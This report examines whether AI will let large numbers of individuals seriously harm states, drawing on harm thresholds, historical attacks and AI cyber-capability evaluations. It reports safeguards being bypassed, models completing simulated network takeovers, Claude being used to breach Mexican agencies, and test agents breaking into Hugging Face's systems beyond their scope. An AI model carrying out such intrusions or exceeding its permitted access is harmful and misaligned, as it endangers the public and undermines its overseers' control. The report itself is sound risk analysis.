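# Whether AI will give many thousands of people the power to harm states, and whether that sets the present apart

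## The claim about AI and the reply that every generation feels special

Writers on security and technology disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will let large numbers of private people seriously harm whole countries. Those who expect it say that many thousands of individuals will soon have a power that once belonged to a few governments, which would set the present apart from earlier times. Critics reply that people in almost every period have thought their own time exceptional, and that we should distrust the same feeling in ourselves.

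The claim concerns the power to harm a state, which is different from the power to govern one. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, explains the difference in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He argues that an actor has to overcome everyone else to seize power, so the actors to watch are the strongest. To destroy, he argues, an actor needs only a kind of attack that is much harder to stop than to carry out, and then the danger comes from whoever is most numerous. In this report, a capable individual is a person who could do a stated level of harm to a state, alone or with a few helpers and without a government's backing. The head count is the number of capable individuals at a given date.

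Having many people able to harm states would matter for more than the damage they could do. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes justified the state as a bargain in which people give up some freedom in return for protection. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* raises the worry that states can't keep their side of the bargain if anyone anywhere can attack anyone else.

### Some terms

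An AI model is a computer program, usually built through automated learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text, computer code or predictions. A large language model is one that works mainly with text. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states*, from June 2026, reports that current frontier models write and debug code, analyse very large datasets, browse the internet, use digital tools and plan work that takes many steps.

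The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it works through tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on a website or hand part of the job to another agent. Agents matter to the question of how many people could harm states because a person who can't program gets little from a good explanation of how to break into a network, but might get a lot from an agent that breaks in for them.

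Developers use safeguards to stop models from helping with harmful tasks. They train models to refuse such requests, and some also run a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic has used one against biological weapons since mid-2025, and Amodei says it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Developers combine several safeguards because any one of them can fail. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

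Safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced), run it on their own machines and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report* puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, argues in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that small, cheap models are already as good as the leading ones, especially when several work together. On either account, safeguards on frontier models only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

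The last term is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use an AI system rather than other tools such as a search engine. Amodei reports that, by Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. It is hard to judge the danger from such a multiple without knowing the original chance of success. A person whose chance doubles from 30% will probably succeed, but one who starts at one in ten thousand will still almost certainly fail.

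### The argument in premises

The writers who make the claim differ in detail, but their reasoning has a common core:

1. To cause great destruction, a person needs both the ability and the motive.
2. Until now, few people outside governments have had the ability.
3. AI gives the ability to many more people.
4. Some of the people who gain it will have the motive, and will act.
5. Therefore states face a danger from individuals that they did not face in earlier periods.

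Premise 1 is close to a truism. Premise 2 is a historical claim, and whether it is true depends on how much damage counts as great, because many people have always been able to derail a train but very few could empty a city. Premises 3 and 4 are predictions, and most of the dispute is about them.

The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that states will not gain enough from the same technology to cancel what individuals gain. If AI finds and repairs the weaknesses in a power company's computers before an attacker arrives, the number of people able to harm the state may never rise, however good the attacker's tools. Schneier argues that in computer security, the skill that lets a model attack software also lets it find and fix the flaws, so he thinks any solution will come from defensive AI.

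### How the claim reached its present form

The idea is older than today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which he expected to dominate the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large-scale activities. Joy argued that people would need only knowledge to use the new technologies, not rare materials or large facilities. He also argued that a small act could have very large effects, because engineered organisms and tiny robots could copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. He feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme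 individuals", and he thought the world was already on the cusp of it.

Joy's essay does discuss intelligent machines, but chiefly as a robot species that might replace humanity, not as advisers to a would-be murderer. He thought people would gain the power to do harm from the knowledge itself, once it had spread.

In 2019 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the worry into a general hypothesis. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed an atomic bomb to be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched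 uranium, both very hard to make.

Bostrom then imagines how this world of "easy nukes" would develop from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard can't persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government ban on physics research leads the excluded physicists to guess at the reason, and scientists abroad make the discovery anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities are destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass and batteries and put the population under constant surveillance, while in his pessimistic version order collapses altogether. Nobody in 1933 knew whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make, and Bostrom concludes that we were lucky they turned out to be hard.

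Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited capacity to stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need global coordination, and people's motives vary so widely that a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would choose mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

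In this scheme, the more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities probably survive. But if the same effort can release a germ that kills billions, civilisation probably falls within a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

An increase in the number of people able to attack a state can make an attempt likely even if nobody's intentions change. If each of N capable people has an independent chance p of deciding to attack in a given period, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose p is one in a million, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 3% with 30,000 capable people and about 63% with a million, and an attempt is almost certain with 30 million. The calculation assumes that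 newly capable people are as likely to attack as those who were already capable, but they may be more or less likely to do so.

Bostrom's argument supports the claim about states less than its fame suggests. He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade, and harm to a single state can be far smaller than that. He also says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does show that nothing guarantees that mass destruction will stay difficult.

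In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) predicted that within a decade "tens of thousands of skilled individuals" would be able to get the information they needed to start new pandemics single-handedly. His forecast was about biotechnology, not AI. He based it on published laboratory protocols for assembling viruses and the falling price of made-to-order DNA, and estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the necessary skill. They did not yet know which virus to make, because science had not identified any that was likely to cause a new pandemic. Once researchers found one and published its genome, thousands of people could make it.

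Esvelt's number doesn't carry over directly to AI, because what people lack is different. In his forecast, the skilled people already exist and lack a piece of information. The argument about AI is that a model supplies the missing information or skill to people who never trained. Literary Hub's *What the Rise of AI-Powered Weapons Reveals* includes the same figure as Esvelt's, an estimate that 30,000 people worldwide have the relevant skills, in a passage about what language models could do for violent groups. But that estimate describes the small group that has the ability before AI spreads it, so it can't also be used to forecast how many will have it afterwards.

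People who write about AI itself tend to predict that more people will gain the power to do harm, and sometimes when, but not how many. Sarah Kreps (2021), in *Democratizing Harm*, observed that only well-funded states and the groups they sponsored had recently been able to use AI in drones, cyberattacks and online influence campaigns, and that cheap commercial products were opening all three to others. Amodei, who quotes Joy at length, makes the stronger claim that "a genius in everyone's pocket" could walk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. He thinks AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He also believes that current models, without safeguards, are nearing the ability to guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. Many millions of people would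 fit that description, though he does not estimate how many would succeed. His evidence comes largely from tests by his own company, which sells the models.

According to Anadolu Agency, the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned in June 2026 that AI might within months be good enough to help people carry out very advanced cyberattacks on governments and critical infrastructure. Schneier found the agencies' statement calmer than the headlines about it, and their advice mostly standard. His own concern is that computers let people do things without having the skill to do them. In 1998 seven expert hackers told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in half an hour, a claim that was plausible only because of their expertise. Later, people with almost no understanding could run attack programs that others had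 written, and the number of potential attackers grew. He expects AI to make that number grow much faster.

Some evidence already supports premise 3 on a smaller scale. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using major AI systems to make bombs more lethal, use captured weapons and study failed attacks. These are the members' own accounts, and they don't show how the group would have done without AI, which we would need to know to measure uplift. The known cases were also smaller than the mass-casualty attacks that heads of AI companies warn of.

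### The reply

The reply is that in most periods many people have believed theirs was the decisive one, and nearly all of them were wrong. We believe the same thing, probably for much the same reasons, so we are probably wrong too.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, directs this argument at AI in particular and asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone treats the present as special. It has some recent history on its side. Joy's cusp is now 26 years old. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction, and the fear helped lead it to war in Iraq. Yet the weapons of this kind that terrorists went on to produce were crude and killed few people, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. (Its author nevertheless thinks that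 AI and synthetic biology have made the danger real this time, which is of course what a believer in the reply would expect to hear.)

This reply is attractive because someone can make it without knowing anything about viruses or computer networks, but that is also its weakness. It gives a reason to suspect that the argument has a false premise, since earlier arguments seemed sound to the people who made them, but it doesn't identify that premise. It also addresses a broader claim than it needs to. A person could consistently believe that AI could multiply the number of people able to cripple a country's hospitals and doubt that this is the most important century in history.

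To decide between the claim and the reply, we have to define serious harm to a state and estimate how many people could cause it before AI. We then need to estimate how many more people AI enables to cause it through cyberattacks or biological attacks, how many of them would try, and how much states gain from AI. We should also check the reply's logic and compare it with the record of earlier warnings. It would help to know which future observations would show either side to be wrong.

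## Define serious harm to a state and count who could cause it before AI

"Serious harm to a state" could mean locking a tax office out of its files for a week or destroying a government. Before AI, thousands of people could probably have done the first, but nobody outside a government could have brought down a large state. So we can't say how many people AI will empower until we specify how much harm we mean, and to which state.

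### A ladder of harm thresholds

A harm threshold is the level of damage above which an act counts as serious harm to a state. Here are five, from the mildest to the worst, each with its own measure:

1. A government service fails for days. The measure is time: most of the people who need the service can't use it for at least three days.
2. The government declares a national emergency because of the act. The measure is the decree itself.
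3. The country loses about 1% of a year's national income. The measure is money, compared with what the country would otherwise have earned.
4. The act kills tens of thousands of people. The measure is a count of deaths, starting at 10,000.
5. The state collapses. For at least a year, the government can't collect taxes, pay its officials or enforce the law in most of its territory.

The exact cut-offs are a matter of choice, and someone could reasonably pick others, as long as they then keep to them.

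The income threshold, one percent of a country's yearly income, is about $300 billion for the United States, about $700 million for Costa Rica and perhaps $20–30 million for Liberia. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and led hospitals to cancel operations. CeSIA's chapter on AI misuse, *Misuse Risks*, puts the damage at over $5 billion. Even if the whole loss had fallen on the United States, it would have been about a sixtieth of the US threshold.

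A different problem with the emergency threshold is that it measures a government's reaction as well as the damage. After a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice in 2016, France extended a state of emergency it had been about to let lapse. Norway declared no emergency in 2011 after one man bombed its government offices and shot dozens of teenagers. The attacks killed similar numbers of people, and Norway has a much smaller population.

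### The head count as a function

N(h, s, t) is the number of people who, at date t, could cause harm of at least level h to state s. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of causing such harm, so we count only people who would have at least an even chance of success within a year of serious effort.

N can't rise as h rises, because everyone who could do the greater harm could also do the lesser one. This is only roughly true of the ladder above, since a person might be able to poison thousands of people but not to shut down a government service. N can also be large for one state and zero for another at the same date. A statement such as "30,000 people can harm a state" is therefore incomplete without h and s, and readers will tend to fill them in with whatever they already fear.

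The word "a" in that statement is also ambiguous. Suppose that for each of 50 small states, 1,000 people could shut down a government service. The number of people who could harm a state is 1,000 if the same people could do it everywhere, but 50,000 if each state has a different 1,000. We can't add the national counts to get a world total unless we know how much they overlap. The exception is contagious germs, which cross borders, so anyone who could start a pandemic could harm nearly every state at once.

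### Ability and access

A person may know how to do something terrible and never be in a position to do it. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing the 149 other people on board. Every airline pilot has the ability to do this, but only a pilot at the controls has the access. A missile crew, by contrast, has access to a weapon that none of its members could build.

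AI can supply ability much more easily than access. It can explain a procedure or carry out the parts that happen on a computer, but it can't put someone in a cockpit or give them plutonium. Where access is scarce, counting everyone with the knowledge will overstate how many people could cause serious harm. The overcount is smaller for attacks over the internet, since anyone in the world can reach a badly defended server.

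### Causing harm and triggering it

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and other great powers joined within days. The war killed millions of soldiers, and Austria-Hungary did not survive it. If we attribute all this to Princip, one teenager with a pistol passed every threshold on the ladder, and AI could not give individuals a power to harm states that no individual had before.

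But Princip had no means to wage a war. The deaths required a series of decisions by emperors, ministers and generals, who controlled the armies and could have decided otherwise. In the twenty years before 1914, assassins also killed a French president, an Austrian empress, an Italian king and an American president, and none of those murders started a great war. Anyone who had tried to cause a world war by shooting a public figure would almost certainly have failed, so by the even-chance standard Princip was not a capable individual at the higher thresholds. (He also wasn't really alone. He had several fellow conspirators in Sarajevo, and officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped to arm them.)

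A workable rule is to count the damage that follows from the attack itself, given a normal emergency response, and to leave out damage that depends on someone powerful choosing to escalate. The rule excludes the great harm states can do themselves by overreacting, even though people who want to provoke them know about it. The ability to provoke a state is old and widespread, so it is little help in judging whether the present is different. A state of emergency counts only if the damage forced it. France's prolonged emergency after Nice wouldn't count, because the country could have functioned without it.

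### The ratio of killers to killed

Some writers prefer a different measure, the number of killers divided by the number of people they kill. Nautilus uses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word "omniviolence" for what can result as this ratio falls, and illustrates it with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, three people fill three lorries with about ten million drones, each an inch across and carrying a gram or so of explosive, and program them to find human targets. If a tenth of the drones succeed, the three people will have killed about a million, a ratio of 3/1,000,000.

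Unlike a head count, the measure shows how much harm one attacker can do. We can also calculate it for real attacks. Two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, a ratio of 1/84. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977, or about 157 each. Each attacker in Russell's scenario would kill some 2,000 times as many people as each hijacker did, so the extreme figure comes from imagination rather than an observed trend.

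The ratio also depends heavily on who counts as a killer. Russell's three men need a factory to make ten million drones. A similar problem affects CeSIA's chapter, which estimates how many people one person could harm with the tools of different periods. It puts the number at about five with a rock, about 100 with a bomb a few hundred years ago, and about 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945, and calls this an exponential trend. But nuclear weapons in 1945 belonged to a state, and no single person could have used one. Without them, the series ends with the bomb, at about 100 people. The project that built the first nuclear weapons employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and if we count them as killers, the ratio is close to one to one.

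Even a correct ratio of victims to killers wouldn't answer the question about states. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, well over 100,000 people killed at least half a million, mostly with simple weapons. The ratio was only a few victims per killer, yet the genocide was one of the worst things to happen to any country in the twentieth century. The ratio also doesn't show how many people could carry out a given attack, and it is undefined for attacks that kill nobody, which include most computer attacks.

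### Leaders with armies and nuclear weapons

Heads of state, more clearly than anyone else, have been able to devastate other states. They aren't capable individuals in the sense used here, because they act through governments, but they are the comparison group for individuals in the claim about AI.

Around 1900, the leaders of about eight great powers could have killed tens of thousands of people in another large country. They would have needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers to obey them, and weeks or months of fighting. Nuclear weapons cut the time and the number of people who had to obey. In 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union had them. Now nine states do: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never officially admitted having them) and North Korea.

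The number of people who can order a launch is a little larger and much less certain. An American president can give the order without another official's consent. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have a briefcase for transmitting orders, and outsiders don't know for sure whether one of them could act alone. India and Pakistan formally give the decision to committees. Between nine and a few dozen people have launch authority, depending on how we count such arrangements, and each needs a chain of officers to carry out the order. As in Princip's case, a leader's first strike might kill far fewer people than the retaliation it provokes.

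So if serious harm means at least tens of thousands of deaths, the phrase "power once held by a few governments" is accurate. For over a century, no more than about ten governments have had that power at any one time.

### The deadliest attacks by one or two people

Attacks by individuals have fallen far short of this level. Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City with a lorry full of homemade explosive that Terry Nichols had helped him prepare. In Norway in 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then attacked a youth camp on the island of Utøya, where 69 more died, nearly all from gunshots. The driver in Nice killed 86 people.

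Some crimes by individuals with no political aim have killed more people than the attacks in Norway and Nice. One was the Germanwings crash, and another was a 2003 arson attack on an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, which killed 192 people. The worst cases therefore killed about 80 to 200 people each, and an attack would have to kill about 50 times as many people as the deadliest of them to reach 10,000.

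It is harder to say whether individuals have become deadlier over time. In 1927 a school official in Bath, Michigan, killed more than 40 people with explosives, so the record rose roughly fourfold between then and 1995. It has barely moved since, despite the internet. But records are a poor guide to trends, because they depend on a handful of events, and the world's population nearly tripled between 1927 and 1995. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij's study of ordinary cases is more informative. *The Enigma of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2010) compared lone-actor terrorism in fifteen countries and found that its casualties had been relatively limited, with no evidence that it was becoming more lethal. The study predates the attacks in Norway and Nice, though two large attacks wouldn't by themselves establish a trend.

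None of these attacks stopped a state from working for long, even though McVeigh and Breivik both bombed government buildings. A determined individual with explosives, guns or vehicles can commit an atrocity, but the harm to the state is mostly political and depends on how the state responds.

### Three computer attacks on countries

Computer attacks are a better test because one person can reach systems that a whole country uses. People often cite Liberia, North Korea and Costa Rica as countries that hackers brought down, and all three attacks happened before AI models could have helped much.

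#### Liberia, 2016

Daniel Kaye, a British-Israeli hacker, launched a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack on Lonestar, Liberia's largest mobile phone and internet company. He used a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as home routers and cameras, to flood the company with more traffic than its systems could handle. When a judge in London sent him to prison, Rahim (2019) reported in *British man jailed for hacking Liberia* that Kaye was thought to be the first person to take an entire nation offline.

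The evidence for a national outage is thin. The security journalist Brian Krebs looked into the story when it first spread in November 2016 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). The operator of Liberia's undersea cable told him that its monitoring showed no downtime in the previous three weeks. The internet company Dyn found that routes into the country had been stable for days. Akamai, another internet company, saw a dip in traffic, but on a public holiday. An attack of more than 500 gigabits per second had certainly targeted a Liberian mobile company, but Krebs's sources said the company's defences responded quickly.

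But when Kaye was sentenced, KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported he had admitted that he knocked out access "for much of the country" without meaning to. The two accounts may be compatible. Lonestar's customers could have lost their connections while the cable and the rest of the network kept working, and the 2016 checks covered only a few weeks of a campaign that lasted from October 2015 to February 2017. In *Lonestar Communications Corporation LLC v Daniel Kaye*, the company's High Court claim for damages, the judge, Foxton (2023), concluded that the worst effects began only in mid-July 2016. He also found that the company's one factual witness had considerably overstated how much he heard about the attacks at the time.

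*Commercial Court delivers judgment in first ever cyber attack claim*, published by One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that represented one of the defendants, reports that Lonestar claimed about $50 million. The court awarded it $3.6 million for lost profits and $0.7 million for wasted spending. A company's lost profit leaves out what its customers lost, so it doesn't measure a country's lost income. As a rough comparison, though, $50 million would have been more than 1% of Liberia's national income, while the $4.3 million awarded was well below 1%.

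Kaye also didn't act entirely alone. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Lonestar successful in first ever “cyber-attack” claim in the Commercial Court* (2023), the chief executive of Lonestar's main competitor directed and paid for the attacks, and another employee gave technical support. Three people with no government behind them still fit the definition of a capable individual with a few helpers. Their attacks probably amounted to serious disruption of one private company, at or just below the lowest threshold.

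Liberia was also an unusually easy target. Poremba (2016), in *Mirai Botnet DDoS Attack on Liberia a Warning of What Could Come*, notes that it had about 4.5 million people, fewer than a tenth of them online, and two internet companies that shared a single fibre-optic cable. Elsewhere, Kaye knocked more than 900,000 Germans offline in November 2016, according to KrebsOnSecurity, though Citi Newsroom reports 124,000 affected customers, including Cologne's main sewage works. Investigators also linked his botnet to attacks on three British banks in January 2017, but the banks' defences held.

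#### North Korea, 2022

North Korea's internet failed at least twice in January 2022. The second failure lasted about six hours, and at its worst point all traffic to and from the country stopped, according to a researcher quoted in *N.Korean internet downed by suspected cyber attacks* (Smith, 2022). Many people would have suspected a foreign government, because North Korea had tested a missile the day before.

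An American hacker calling himself P4x then claimed responsibility, showed *Wired* screen recordings as proof, and denied working for any government, according to Data Center Dynamics' *North Korean internet outages caused by US hacker with a grudge*. North Korean agents had tried to hack him, and he was angry that the US government had not visibly responded. He compared the work to a small or medium-sized penetration test, the kind of trial break-in companies pay for. The World's *Meet the guy who single-handedly took down North Korea’s internet* (2024) later identified him as Alejandro Caceres.

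This is the clearest case of one person disrupting a national network, although the attribution rests mainly on his own claim and recordings. But the six-hour disruption did little harm and falls short of the lowest threshold, because very few North Koreans use the global internet. Estimates put the share with access at a small fraction of 1% of about 25 million people. Data Center Dynamics also says that users inside the country could still reach foreign sites, which seems inconsistent with a complete loss of traffic. The network was also fragile before his attack. *North Korea suffers internet blackout* (Frizell, 2014) reported that it had gone completely offline in December 2014, apparently also because of a DDoS attack.

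#### Costa Rica, 2022

The attack on Costa Rica did much more damage. In April 2022 Conti, a Russia-based gang, attacked the government with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang demanded $10 million and later $20 million, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022). When Costa Rica refused to pay, the gang published more than 670 gigabytes of government data. The attack took tax and customs systems offline and affected 27 public institutions, by the president's count in SecurityWeek. NBC News' *Costa Rica, 'under assault' is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks* attributes a later attack to another group, Hive.

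Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency at his first council meeting. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this was believed to be the first such declaration over a computer attack. The case therefore passes the emergency threshold, but the declaration is weaker evidence of serious harm than it first seems. According to NBC News' *Costa Rica declares state of emergency over ransomware attack*, it let Chaves hire outside security experts without waiting for the legislature. That power would have been useful to him even if the damage had been moderate. The declaration was also one of three national emergency decrees he signed, according to *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

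The best-known estimate of Costa Rica's loss is $125 million, a little under 0.2% of national income. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* attributes it to the country's foreign trade chamber, which published it in the first days of the attack, so it can't include everything that came later. The International Monetary Fund projected growth of 3.6% for 2022 in a report from before Chaves took office, and put it at 4.3% in a later report. Growth might have been higher still without the attack, so these figures don't rule out a loss of 1% of national income, but they give no sign of one.

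It is also unclear how many people were responsible. Conti's public messages credited an individual or group called "unc1756". DataBreaches' *Conti abandons all pretense at professionalism, issues increasingly strident threats* (2022) suggests that this may have been partly to make one person take the blame, so that nobody would accuse Russia of attacking another government. Whoever was responsible had the backing of an established criminal business, including its tools and its name. The messages also threatened to overthrow the government, but experts told SecurityWeek that this was highly unlikely to happen.

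### Filling in the ladder

The table gives rough orders of magnitude for N, with a row for leaders for comparison. "Large" means a big, rich state such as France or the United States, and "small" means one with a few million people and little to spend on defending its computers. Only the leaders' row is a count. The zeros are there because no case or plausible method is known, and cells marked "g" are guesses.

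| Who, and what harm | About 1900 | About 1950 | About 2000 | About 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders able to kill tens of thousands in a large state | about 10 | under 10 | about 10 | about 10 |
| Individuals: service down for days, small state | hundreds (g) | hundreds (g) | thousands (g) | tens of thousands (g) |
| Individuals: service down for days, large state | hundreds (g) | hundreds (g) | thousands (g) | thousands (g) |
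| Individuals: damage forces an emergency, small state | 10–100 (g) | 10–100 (g) | 10–100 (g) | 100–1,000 (g) |
| Individuals: damage forces an emergency, large state | 0–10 (g) | 0–10 (g) | 0–100 (g) | 10–100 (g) |
| Individuals: loss of 1% of income, large state | 0 | 0–10 (g) | 0–100 (g) | 0–100 (g) |
| Individuals: tens of thousands of deaths, large state | 0 | 0–10 (g) | 0–100 (g) | 0–100 (g) |
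| Individuals: collapse of a large state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1900 the people who could stop a government service for days were mostly insiders, such as an engineer at a central telegraph office. Computer networks let outsiders do it too. In May 2000 a young man in Manila released a program called ILOVEYOU that spread by email, and the Pentagon and the British Parliament shut down their email systems to contain it. Later, attackers began to share their tools. The code for Mirai, the program behind Kaye's botnet, leaked in September 2016, and other people soon built large botnets from it. The guess for small states in 2020 is therefore as high as tens of thousands, although it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

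The guesses for mass deaths are above zero mainly because some people who had worked in governments' biological weapons programmes might have been able to obtain or recreate a contagious germ. Nobody has done so and killed tens of thousands of people, but that is weak evidence that nobody could, since those people may never have wanted to try.

If these figures are even roughly right, the premise that few people outside governments could do great harm before AI is true at the upper thresholds but false at the lowest. Tens of thousands of people may already have been able to interrupt a small state's services in 2020. If AI let that many people cause mass deaths in a large state, the number able to do so would have grown at least a hundredfold.

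### Common mistakes in counting

The easiest mistake is to change the threshold for serious harm partway through an argument. For example, a writer might point out that one man disrupted a country's internet, add that AI will give many more people his skills, and conclude that thousands of people will be able to destroy nations. Suppose that 10,000 people could interrupt a service, that 100 could kill tens of thousands, and that each person has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then about 1% for the interruption and 0.01% for the mass killing. Using the 10,000 figure for mass killing would overstate the danger a hundredfold. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by citing the lack of mass deaths as evidence that individuals can't disrupt a hospital system.

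Another mistake is to treat small states like large ones. More than half of UN members have fewer than ten million people, and together they hold only about 4% of the world's population. So even if an individual could cripple most of the world's countries, most people could still live in countries that no individual can cripple.

The last is to count groups as individuals. Conti was a gang, and a team carried out the attacks of 11 September. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had thousands of members and a lot of money. If an attack needs ten specialists, 10,000 specialists in the world make at most 1,000 separate teams, and in practice far fewer, because the members have to find one another and any of them might go to the police. Such an attack adds nobody to N if nine helpers are more than "a few". But if AI agents could do the work of the other nine,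 all 10,000 specialists would become capable individuals, even though none had learned anything new.

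## Estimate how many people AI enables to attack a state's computers

If AI agents can do the work of a team of hackers, the number of people who can attack a state's computers depends less on how many hackers there are than on how many people can get and direct such an agent. Computer attacks are a good place to look for this change because testers can measure how far an agent gets through a practice attack, and real intrusions often leave records. To estimate the number of people, we need to know what the best models can do, who can use them without effective safeguards, how much skill the user still needs, and how badly an attack would harm a state.

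### What the best models can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

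A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

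With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The longer trend is more convincing. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. In a separate set of AISI exercises, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that AISI thinks would take a human expert at least eight hours each.

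Attackers can also get further with the same model by spending more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the two simulations, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance kept rising as the testers let them use more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

These simulations are easier than real attacks. AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but doesn't know whether it could attack well-defended ones.

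The even-chance standard for a capable individual isn't very demanding against a network that weak. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, two independent attempts have a 51% chance of at least one success. But a failed first attempt may alert the victim, which makes the second harder. The attacker also has to find a network that is badly defended and important to the state.

OpenAI claims much more for its own GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) places the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a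 hardened web browser, using previously unknown flaws.

This is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and a reputation for power can help sell a model. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first it is limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Even if its judgement is right, someone would have to do more than break into a hardened computer to stop a government service for days.

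This estimate excludes harm that AI agents cause without anyone intending it. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The breach of the Mexican government

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found records of the operation, including long conversations with Claude, and published a technical report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* quotes the report's list of losses, which includes 195 million identities and tax records, 15.5 million vehicle records and almost 6 million property records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million presumably includes companies, dead people or duplicates.

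Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) describes a single hacker and reports that Gambit doesn't think a foreign government was involved. Live Science describes a small group. Both descriptions fit the definition of a capable individual, who may have a few helpers.

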